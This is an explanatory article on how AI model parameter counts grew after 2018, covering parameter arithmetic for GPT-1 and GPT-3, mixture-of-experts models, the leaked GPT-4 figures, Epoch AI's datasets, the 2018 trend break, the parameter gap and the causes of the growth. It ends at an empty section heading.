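# The growth in AI model parameter counts after 2018: the evidence, the causes and the problem of closed models

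## What a parameter count measures and where "four orders of magnitude" comes from

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the usual measure of the model's size. OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, has about 117 million parameters. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly has 1.8 trillion, about 15,000 times as many. That is an increase of a little over four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in less than five years.

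Whether parameter counts grew by four orders of magnitude depends on which model ends the comparison and which parameters are counted. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, and according to leaks, the model leaves most of its parameters unused on any given word.

Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares parameters to knobs. During training, the computer shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with what comes next, and turns every knob slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training, the knobs stay fixed. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens on average. People easily confuse token counts, which measure text, with parameter counts, which measure the model, because both now run into the trillions.

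### From an architecture to a count

The models in this history are mostly transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is called the hidden dimension, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Both parts multiply the lists by matrices, and the entries of those matrices are parameters. A model's size is the total number of entries in its matrices.

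Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this sum for the standard design. Attention needs four matrices of d × d entries, which makes 4d². The feed-forward part stretches the list to 4d numbers and shrinks it back again, with one matrix of 4d² entries for each step, which makes 8d². Hence:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d², plus embeddings

The embeddings are lookup tables. One table holds d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The GPT models have another that holds d numbers for each position in the context window, the longest stretch of text the model can take in at once.

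The formula is useful for GPT-1 because *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes the model without stating its parameter count. The paper gives 12 layers, a hidden dimension of 768, a vocabulary built from 40,000 merged character sequences and a window of 512 tokens. The layers hold 12 × 12 × 768², or 84.9 million parameters, and the embeddings add (40,000 + 512) × 768, or 31.1 million. The total is 116 million, within 1% of the 117 million that people usually quote.

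*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288. The layers therefore contain 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion, parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, the embeddings add 0.6 billion. The total is 174.6 billion, which matches the figure in the paper's appendix and is usually rounded to 175 billion. GPT-3 has eight times as many layers as GPT-1 and is sixteen times as wide. Because the formula squares the width, its layers have 8 × 16², or 2,048, times as many parameters, and most of that increase came from width.

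Embeddings make up 27% of GPT-1's parameters but only 0.4% of GPT-3's, so whether to count them matters mostly for small models. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of their definition of model size because performance tracked size much more cleanly without them. On their definition GPT-1 has 85 million parameters, and the growth to GPT-3 is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 3.2. The smallest GPT-3 model has the same 12 layers and the same width as GPT-1, but its official size is 125 million because its vocabulary is larger and its context window is longer. In the notes to *gpt-2*, the code release for their 2019 model, OpenAI's researchers admitted that their original parameter counts were wrong. They had given the smallest GPT-2 as 117 million, but the formula gives about 124 million.

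These are small errors next to a thousandfold growth. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues collected the sizes of 238 models for *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022). They found that they could usually work out a missing parameter count from the architecture, while their estimates of training compute had more room for error. This method requires the developer to publish the architecture, which often doesn't happen with closed models, the ones people can use only through the developer's service.

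A single number for size is useful partly because models of equal size but different shape mostly behave similarly. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 6 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,288 to one with 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,600. The 6-layer model's prediction error was within 3% of the 48-layer model's.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token, as does PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model that Google presented in April 2022. Engineers call such models dense. In the common design of a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. In a dense model the two numbers are the same.

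A mixture of experts is attractive because it lowers the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, point out that a dense model has to load every parameter onto the chip for every token it generates. By their calculation, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, the speed they wanted for comfortable reading. A mixture of experts gets round this by loading only some of its parameters for each token.

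According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and uses two of them at a time. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI*, which repeats the same leaked design, adds 55 billion parameters that every token shares. Together, these figures give 1,831 billion parameters in total (16 × 111 + 55) and 277 billion active parameters (2 × 111 + 55), which HackerNoon rounds to 280 billion. If the leak is right, GPT-4 uses about 15% of its parameters for any one token.

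Neither the total nor the active parameter count alone describes the size of a mixture-of-experts model. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, such a model is more efficient at inference than a dense model with the same total count but less efficient than a dense model with the same active count. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates the second comparison with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) that stores about 30 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion. Compared with a dense 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, it took up roughly 70 gigabytes of memory against 17 and produced 4,618 tokens a second against 12,767, so its active count alone would have been a poor guide to what it takes to run. The memory figures include the serving software's own allocations and therefore overstate what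 the parameters alone take up. On 256 school mathematics problems, the larger model got three more right.

### Training compute

Active parameters are the right count for the arithmetic of training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter, so two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, so four more. Hence:

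training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Multiplying 6 by GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and the 300 billion tokens OpenAI trained it on gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure that Brown and colleagues report. This rule leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, that part is little more than 1% of the rest for GPT-3.

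The distinction between active and total parameters already mattered in 2020. Google's T5 has one set of parameters for processing the input and another for generating the output, and each token passes through only one of them. Brown and colleagues therefore counted half of T5's parameters when they estimated its compute. The distinction matters more for GPT-4, which The Decoder reports was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. With 280 billion active parameters, the rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times GPT-3's compute. Using the total of 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and overestimate the compute more than sixfold.

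Size and training compute also don't always rise together. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists 780 billion training tokens for PaLM, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the leaked figures, GPT-4 had about half as many active parameters as PaLM but took nearly nine times as much compute, because it was trained on about seventeen times as much text.

### The headline calculation

The phrase "four orders of magnitude" is older than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, a web summary of the study by Villalobos and colleagues, uses it for the growth of language models from 2018 to 2022. The paper's abstract gives five orders for the same period. The same data can produce both figures. Model sizes after 2018 range from about 30 million to 2 trillion parameters, a difference of 4.8 orders, while the fitted growth rate of 0.9 orders a year gives 3.6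 orders over four years.

The version that ends with GPT-4 combines two increases. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) says parameter counts grew by a factor of 1,000 from GPT-1 to GPT-3 in two years, then by a factor of 10 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in the next two years and nine months. He rounds both factors down from about 1,500 and 10.3, whose product is about 15,400, or 4.2 orders of magnitude.

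Here is the same calculation with different end points, always starting from GPT-1's 117 million in June 2018.

| End point | Date | Parameters | Multiple of GPT-1 | Orders of magnitude | Years | Orders per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1,500 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| PaLM (dense) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 4,600 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, reported total | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 15,400 | 4.2 | 4.75 | 0.9 |
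| GPT-4, reported active | March 2023 | 280 billion | 2,400 | 3.4 | 4.75 | 0.7 |

Growth since GPT-1 reaches four orders of magnitude only with GPT-4's total parameter count, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give details of the architecture, "including model size", citing competition and safety. The 1.8 trillion figure comes from the leak. Epoch AI grades the entries in its model database by how far off they could be, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces the grades. An estimate based on a detailed leak typically gets a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way. The grade reflects whichever of a model's size, data and compute is least certain, so the size may well be known more precisely. If the full interval did apply to the size, the growth from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would be between 3.2 and 5.2 orders of magnitude.

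The comparison is also uneven because GPT-1 is dense and uses all 117 million of its parameters on every token, while GPT-4 uses only a fraction of its 1.8 trillion. Counting only active parameters for both models reduces the growth to 3.4 orders of magnitude, or 0.7 a year, and makes GPT-4 only 1.6 times the size of GPT-3. By that count, PaLM is the largest model in the table.

Total parameter counts, used consistently, show growth of four orders of magnitude even without GPT-4. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) lists Google's Switch, a mixture-of-experts model that appeared in January 2021, at 1.5 trillion parameters. That figure, which Google published, is 4.1 orders of magnitude above GPT-1. But counting totals also puts nearly all the growth before early 2021 and almost none in the next two years, since the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 is only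 a fifth higher than Switch's. Villalobos and colleagues had warned in 2022 that early mixture-of-experts models could distort the trend, because developers can make them much bigger than dense ones.

Growth in dense models' parameter counts also slowed. Counts rose by 3.2 orders of magnitude in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then by another half an order in the nearly two years from GPT-3 to PaLM. An average of 0.9 or 1.0 orders a year describes neither period well. The measured growth also depends on the starting point. Google's BERT came out four months after GPT-1, and its large version has about 350 million parameters. GPT-4's reported total is 3.7 orders larger than that.

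The best like-for-like comparison is between GPT-1 and PaLM. Both models are dense, Google published PaLM's size, and anyone can calculate GPT-1's from its architecture. The parameter count grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly four, in just under four years.

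## The evidence for a break in the trend around 2018

GPT-1, GPT-3 and PaLM show how fast the largest language models grew after 2018, but finding out whether growth was slower before then also requires earlier data. On a chart whose vertical axis rises in factors of ten, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a break in the trend appears as a change in its slope. Most of the evidence for a break in parameter counts comes from a single dataset, which began in 2021 with 139 models. Epoch AI maintains the dataset and had expanded it to 3,731 models by November 2026.

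### The datasets and the fitted lines

Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón compiled the first version of the dataset from hundreds of technical papers and described it in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021). They saw no change in how fast parameter counts grew around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took off. For language models, though, growth seemed to speed up somewhere between 2016 and 2018.

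Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón judged the slopes by eye. From 2000 until the break, parameter counts in every domain doubled every 18 to 24 months. After the break, the parameter counts of language models doubled every 3 to 5 months, or every 4 to 8 months according to another passage of the same article. The researchers claimed only weak support for the break. They called their data biased and noisy, and offered readers $5 for each mistake reported to them.

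A year later, Villalobos and colleagues used regressions on 238 models instead of judging the trend by eye. Each model met at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or deployment in an important setting such as a widely used search engine. They took the logarithm of each parameter count and fitted one straight line to the models from before 2018 and another to the later ones. The slope of each line gives the growth in orders of magnitude per year. They also fitted separate lines to the later models below 20 billion parameters and above 70 billion, because hardly any fell in between.

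| Models | Number | Range of sizes | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 10 to 30 million | 0.1 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 30 million to 2 trillion | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below the gap | 102 | 30 million to 20 billion | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above the gap | 27 | 70 billion to 2 trillion | 0 | no trend | 0.00 |

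R² is the share of the variation in model size, on a logarithmic scale, that the line explains. It falls by half after 2018, so a model's date predicts its size less well than before, even though average size grew faster. The slope is still estimated fairly precisely, with a range of 3.5 to 4.3 months for the doubling time.

The wide scatter in model sizes also explains why Villalobos and colleagues give two totals for growth in these years, five orders of magnitude and four. Five is the distance between the smallest and largest models, which includes some of the ordinary spread of sizes within any one year, while the fitted line through the middle of the data rises by four.

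According to these regressions, model sizes grew about nine times as fast after 2018 as before, with a doubling time of 4.2 months instead of 39.1. But the earlier period starts in 1952, and only about a fifth of the models date from before 2010, so some fifty early systems strongly affect the slope of the pre-2018 line. Growth after 2018 was four to six times as fast compared with the doubling time of 18 to 24 months that Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón estimated for the years from 2000. The 2022 paper fits separate lines before and after 2018, a year that stands out on the chart, but reports no test of whether another year or a gradual acceleration would fit as well.

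The break occurred mostly in language models. Before 2018, all four of the paper's categories (vision, language, games and other) grew at about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. Afterwards, language and "other", which includes speech, drawing and systems that combine text with images, grew fastest. Vision models grew at a moderate pace, and game-playing systems slowed down. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the recent surge to recommendation systems as well as language models. The largest system in the 2021 dataset was a 12-trillion-parameter model that Facebook used for recommendations.

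### One steep line or two clusters

Villalobos and colleagues thought two separate trends might explain the data after 2018 better than a single line. On their chart, the models fall into two clusters, one on each side of the gap. On this reading, growth in the size of most models sped up from 0.1 to 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. GPT-3 then opened a separate class of very large models in 2020, and sizes in that class didn't grow over the next two years. The slope of 0.9 comes from fitting one line to both developments.

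The evidence that model size stayed flat in the upper cluster is thin, because the cluster has only 27 models. The paper gives their doubling time as 209 months, while the web summary gives minus 14.2 months, which would mean that they were shrinking. Both numbers come from a slope so close to zero that its sign is uncertain, with a range of −0.4 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The language models in this cluster seem to shrink slightly over time, but Villalobos and colleagues attribute this to two early mixture-of-experts models from Google, GShard and Switch. The trend is flat without those two models.

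Sorting models by size before fitting the lines tends to make the lines too flat. A laboratory's models drop out of the lower cluster once they grow past 20 billion parameters, and the upper cluster excludes models below 70 billion, however early their date. The figures of 0.5 and zero therefore probably underestimate how fast developers were scaling up. Villalobos and colleagues raised a related worry, that dividing so few models into three groups by date and size risks overfitting, which means finding a pattern in noise.

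The trend breaks around 2018 whether the later models are read as a single line or as two clusters, since even the lower estimate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year is five times the earlier rate. A single line implies that the largest models kept growing nearly tenfold each year, while two clusters imply that they had levelled off by 2022. The dense models fit the second reading better, because PaLM was only three times the size of GPT-3, which came out two years earlier.

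### The parameter gap

Derek Jones first pointed out the gap in model sizes in *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (2022). He plotted the sizes of about a hundred models against their dates and found a clear gap between 10 and 100 billion parameters. He thought the models above it came from laboratories with purpose-built computers, which had enough memory for more parameters.

GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, which left a gap of one order of magnitude in model sizes. Google's FLAN reduced the gap to 0.91 orders of magnitude in 2021. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 0.61, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, reduced it to 0.54, so that it ran from 20 to 70 billion parameters.

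#### Could it be chance?

Villalobos and colleagues tested this with a simple model of how sizes come about:

log(size) = β × year + noise

Here β is the slope of the trend and the noise follows a normal distribution. They fitted the slope and the amount of noise to the real data, then generated 238 artificial model sizes, one for each real publication date. In each artificial dataset they looked for the widest gap with at least ten models on either side. Searching for gaps at any model size allows for the fact that people noticed the real gap before testing it. After 10,000 runs, they estimated the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000.

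That number is less precise than it looks. An event with those odds would usually not happen even once in 10,000 runs, so the figure must be extrapolated from the gaps that did occur. The simulation also uses one slope for the whole period since 1952, although the paper argues that the slope changed in 2018.

The result for language models alone is more informative, but much weaker. Only language models and the "other" category had reached the sizes in question, so the vision and game systems in the full simulation had little relevance. The chance of such a gap was 0.23 among the "other" systems, which is unremarkable, and 1 in 50 among the 71 language models. That makes pure chance unlikely for language models, but it doesn't give the near-certainty that 1 in 100,000 suggests.

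Some language models did exist in the range. Anthropic had trained one with 52 billion parameters, but it didn't meet the criteria for the dataset. The dataset also leaves out others, such as a 62-billion-parameter PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver, because it includes only the largest model from each paper. Villalobos and colleagues accepted that this explains some of the gap, but they still found it odd that almost no published paper had a largest model in the range.

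#### Explanations for the gap

One possible explanation is a jump in cost. A model of up to about 20 billion parameters could be trained on the chips inside a single machine, while a larger one had to be spread over several machines, which took much extra engineering. Once a team had done that work, going from 40 to 60 billion parameters added less to the cost than going from 20 to 40, so teams had little reason to stop just past the threshold. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that the threshold existed, but not that crossing it was expensive enough to empty the whole range. The practitioners they wrote to hadn't mentioned it as a major factor in choosing a size.

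A similar threshold applies when people run a finished model. A single chip of the time could hold a model of 20 billion parameters but not one of 40 billion, and EleutherAI told the researchers that this was why it had stopped at 20 billion. Other groups that also wanted to widen access chose larger models. Meta's OPT-175B needed 16 chips to run, and the BigScience collaboration was training a model with 176 billion parameters.

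Villalobos and colleagues thought that competition with GPT-3 was the best-supported explanation. GPT-3 had shown that scaling worked, and a rival usually needed a model at least as large to beat it at generating text. A model with 40 billion parameters would have been expensive and probably still worse than GPT-3. Teams that weren't trying to beat GPT-3 had no need to go beyond 20 billion.

The paper's list of language models fits this explanation well. Of the 14 models above the gap, ten qualified as notable because they set a record in generating English, Chinese or Korean text. Of the 15 below it, only one did, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, which came out three months before GPT-3. The others were notable for reasons such as a new algorithm, a record in language understanding or a model for Arabic. Villalobos and colleagues compiled these reasons from quick glances at the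 abstracts, but a few errors would not erase a difference of ten to one.

Under this explanation, every large jump should leave a gap, but the earlier jumps didn't. Word2Vec, a Google system for representing words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times the size of its predecessors, and models soon filled in the sizes below it. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 was different because the jump was expensive and because scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, had given researchers a reason to pay for it.

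They were more willing to reject two other explanations. Jones's purpose-built computers can't account for the gap, because most models on both sides of it ran on the kinds of chips that cloud providers rent out. The difference in resources between large companies and everyone else can't account for it either, because Microsoft, Google and Facebook all published models both below and above the gap. Nobody fully explained why those companies published so few models in between.

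#### Did the gap fill?

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters to disappear within a couple of years, and models have since appeared inside it, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters in total, and OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, highlights the OLMo model for matching much larger models on several benchmarks. It did so through careful selection of its training data, which shows that a model of intermediate size can still perform well. Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), a press release from a technology research firm, also describes a fast-growing category of midsized open models. Nobody seems to have rerun the 2022 simulation on newer data, so it is unclear how completely the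 gap has filled. The gap was a feature of the first two years after GPT-3 and should not be treated as an inherent feature of model sizes.

### How the choice of models affects the trend

A dataset of notable models is a poor sample of all models, and some of its biases change over time in a way that could steepen the trend line after 2018. One probably comes from the benchmark criterion. In 2013 a researcher could set a record with a clever design of modest size, but by 2021 setting a record in text generation usually meant training a very large model, so the criterion favored size much more strongly. Small, useful models can also qualify through citations, but these take years to build up. A paper from late 2021 had only months to collect 1,000 citations before Villalobos and colleagues published their results, so recent models had to qualify more often under the other criteria.

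Counting only the largest model in each paper probably biases the data in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, for example, describes models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and only the largest is counted. As it became common to publish a family of models at different sizes, this rule raised the later points more than the earlier ones. Epoch AI's 2021 article also reports a bias towards papers that stated their parameter counts plainly, "in particular larger models" built to test how large a model could get. It lists further biases towards academic publications, papers in English and systems that the compilers found interesting.

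Coverage is also uneven. According to Epoch AI's documentation, in June 2026 the full database held 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards, but only 131 from 2010 to 2018 and 215 models of any kind from before 2010. The earliest entries come from textbooks and reviews, which tend to include the systems that later proved important, while later entries come from something closer to a systematic search.

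The evidence for a break depends heavily on whether Word2Vec is included. Its large version, from 2014, has around 10 billion parameters, about 85 times as many as GPT-1, which came out four years later. Villalobos and colleagues treated it as an outlier. This was reasonable because Word2Vec is essentially a lookup table that stores a list of numbers for each word, and processing a word involves only that word's entry. If it counted as an ordinary language model, the record size would have grown only about 17-fold between 2014 and GPT-3, and much of the break would vanish. Older systems raise the same difficulty. Hiero, a machine-translation program from 2005, was large for its time because its parameter count grew with its vocabulary.

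The early mixture-of-experts models GShard and Switch also distort the trend. The regression includes them at their full size, which pulls the later part of the line upwards. With both kinds of model in the data, "parameter" means something different in 2014, 2018 and 2021. The break is clearest for models that use all their parameters on every token.

These biases cannot account for the growth of the largest dense language models. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, regardless of how the dataset was compiled. The biases do affect the slope of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, because it was fitted to a selected and changing set of models. It is probably too high as a growth rate for language models in general.

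### Training compute and the move to language

Growth in training compute did not also speed up in 2018, as it should have if developers had suddenly started to build everything on a larger scale. Villalobos and colleagues found the 2018 date for parameter counts surprising because an earlier study by some of the same researchers had put the rise in training compute at around 2015. They suggested that the difference might reflect a shift of interest towards language models, which have many parameters for the amount of compute they take.

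The largest training runs changed domain during these years. They were mostly for image classifiers from about 2012 to 2015, then for game-playing systems for several years, and for language models from about 2019. The ratio of parameters to training compute differs greatly between these domains. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012, but took nearly five orders of magnitude more compute to train. Most of that compute went into generating games for the program to learn from. AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to choose each move, and a game of Go lasts about 200 moves. A language model learns from existing text written by people, so its training requires no comparable computation to generate data.

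The size of the largest models could therefore stall while the biggest compute budgets went to game-playing systems, then rise sharply when those budgets moved to language models. This would produce a break in parameter counts even if compute grew smoothly throughout.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of training compute supports this account, and it tests for breaks more carefully than the work on parameters did. Epoch fitted a plain exponential, one with a kink, one with a sudden jump, and a curve whose growth rate rises continuously. It compared the fits using a score that rewards closeness to the data and penalizes complexity, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamplings of the AI models.

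For notable models as a whole, compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, and no alternative reliably fit the data better than a plain exponential. When the researchers allowed the growth rate to change once, the best date for the change was December 2018, with faster growth afterwards. That date is consistent with the break in parameter counts, but the model with a break did better than the plain exponential in only 42% of the resamplings. The 90% range for the date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, so the data were compatible with a break in almost any year, or with no break.

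Among frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as the ten with the most training compute at any given time, growth in compute clearly slowed around 2018, to a factor of 4.2 a year. A trend with a kink fit the data better than a plain exponential in every resampling, though the kink could fall anywhere between late 2016 and mid-2019. This result leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, whose enormous compute went mostly into simulated games. With them included, growth slowed more sharply, to a factor of 3.3 a year.

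From June 2017 to May 2024, the compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, about twice the rate for AI models in general. Growth in the ten largest slowed to a factor of about 5 a year in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3, when they had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. Epoch AI thinks language models started from a low base, grew quickly while catching up, and then could grow only as fast as everyone else's budgets.

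The growth in dense model sizes is also consistent with this explanation. It was very fast up to GPT-3, while language models were catching up, and much slower afterwards. The compute data can't prove that the catch-up caused the break in parameters, but they make it unlikely that AI training in general suddenly accelerated in 2018. The change was mainly in which kind of model received the most compute, and it led to a period of very fast growth for language models.

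### Other growth rates and the current data

Published growth rates for model size differ by more than a factor of four, even when they cover some of the same years. At the high end, *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), a paper on the limits of computer memory, reports that leading transformers grew 410-fold in size every two years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) puts the growth of leading language models at roughly tenfold a year. Both papers track leading models, whereas the regressions by Villalobos and colleagues include all notable models. At the low end, Our World in Data reported in January 2025 that parameter counts had doubled about every year since 2010.

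The rates are easier to compare in common units:

| Source | What it follows | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Memory Wall* | leading transformers | 1.3 | 2.8 months |
| *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* | leading language models | 1.0 | 3.6 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues, single line | notable models, 2018 to 2022 | 0.9 | 4.2 months |
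| Villalobos and colleagues, below the gap | notable models up to 20 billion parameters, 2018 to 2022 | 0.5 | 8 months |
| Our World in Data | AI models since 2010 | 0.3 | 12 months |
| Omdia | frontier models since 2021 | 0.02 | about 14 years |

Our World in Data's figure of a doubling every year is compatible with the 4.2-month doubling time, because it comes from a single line fitted through a period with a fast stretch in the middle. Suppose that sizes grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year from 2010 to mid-2018, by 0.9 a year for the next four years, and then not at all until October 2024, where Our World in Data's chart ended at the time. The total is about 4.5 orders of magnitude in a little under 15 years, or 0.3 a year, which is a doubling every 12 months. This is only a rough estimate, since a regression doesn't simply join the first point to the last, but it shows that a doubling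 every year can be a fair average for the whole period without describing any part of it well.

Omdia reports the sharpest slowdown, with frontier models growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 and about 5% a year since. Omdia sells the full analysis and doesn't explain in its release how it treats models of undisclosed size, so the 5% figure deserves less weight than the general pattern.

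That pattern also appears in Epoch AI's own data. Stanford HAI, using a copy of the database made on 12 February 2026, reports that parameter counts rose steeply until 2022 and that the reported figures have grown little since, with the largest staying near a trillion for three years. The fast growth that began around 2018 therefore seems to have lasted about four years, or only two for dense models. Stanford HAI adds that the reported figures probably understate the real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their leading models.

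Missing parameter counts seriously weaken any new regression. In November 2026 Epoch AI's database had a count for 2,377 of its 3,731 models, or 64%, and the missing counts include many that would determine the slope for the largest models. In January 2025 the highest count in Epoch AI's data, according to Our World in Data, was 1.6 trillion, for QMoE, so the data can't have included the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4.

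The rules for inclusion have also changed since 2022. Epoch AI's documentation now sets the citation threshold at 5,000 instead of 1,000, and a model can qualify on training cost alone if it cost more than a million dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher. The cost criterion favours large models. If someone repeated the 2022 regressions on today's list of notable models, part of any difference in the results would come from the new rules. They would have to apply the old criteria to the new data to isolate that part.

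## Why language models grew so fast from 2018 to 2022

Developers trained language models with far more compute after 2018. Between 2018 and 2020, they used nearly all of the increase to make the models larger, though they could have used it to train on more text instead.

### The record models

The table lists the largest language models of their time. Mixture-of-experts models held the overall record from mid-2020, so Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM set records only among dense models.

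| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Design | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million | dense | A model trained on plain text adapts to many tasks with little redesign |
| October 2018 | BERT (large) | Google | 355 million | dense | One model can be the starting point for most language tasks |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | dense | A language model can do some tasks without training on them |
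| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | dense | Splitting every layer over eight chips is efficient |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | dense | Language understanding keeps improving with size |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | dense | Better use of chip memory makes room for more parameters |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | dense | A model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt |
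| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion | mixture of experts | A huge translation model can be cheap to train |
| January 2021 | Switch | Google | 1.6 trillion | mixture of experts | One expert per token is enough |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | dense | Dense models can reach three times GPT-3's size |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | dense | A dense model can train on 6,144 chips |

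Developers kept building larger models partly because they kept performing better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reported 66.5% accuracy for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, up from a previous best of 63.2%. Turing-NLG reached 68.0% with twice the parameters. Some researchers took this small gain as a sign that expanding hardware and data was no longer the way to improve models. Brown and colleagues disagreed, and GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with a few examples in the prompt. Part of the test had leaked into GPT-3's training text, but the model scored 86.0% on the passages that had not leaked, so the leak can't explain the improvement.

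### Training without labels

For most of the 2010s, researchers usually trained neural networks on labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. People had to write the labels, and the cost limited the size of the datasets. In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the text itself, so researchers can use any text without anyone labelling it. BERT learned to predict hidden words from the words around them, while the GPT models learned to predict the next token.

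Large models need a lot of text because they otherwise overfit their training examples and do worse on new ones. A formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their experiments implies that a model of GPT-2's size needs about 30 billion tokens to train fully without noticeable overfitting. Labelled datasets for adapting a language model to a single task typically had only thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

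The web still had plenty of text in 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) puts GPT-2's training data at 40 gigabytes and GPT-3's at 570. Brown and colleagues got the 570 gigabytes by filtering 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then added books, Wikipedia and other sources. They used less than half of the filtered crawl to train GPT-3, although they repeated the sources they thought best, including Wikipedia, which they used about 3.4 times.

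The transformer made it practical to train on so much text. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. This parallel processing suits graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations simultaneously. Transformers also make better use of long passages. When Kaplan and colleagues compared them with LSTMs, the most common recurrent design, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones.

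In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers at Stanford named the resulting systems "foundation models". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* defines a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The researchers considered "language model" too narrow, because the approach was spreading to images, speech and proteins, and "general-purpose model" misleading, because such a model is unfinished and needs adapting. They date the start of the era to around the end of 2018. Training language models on plain text was one specialty within language research before 2019, but after BERT most of the field built on that method.

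Self-supervised learning and the transformer removed a limit on model growth and made large training bills easier to justify, since one model could now serve many purposes. They did not determine how fast models would grow, because self-supervised learning is decades old and the transformer dates from 2017.

### The 2020 scaling law

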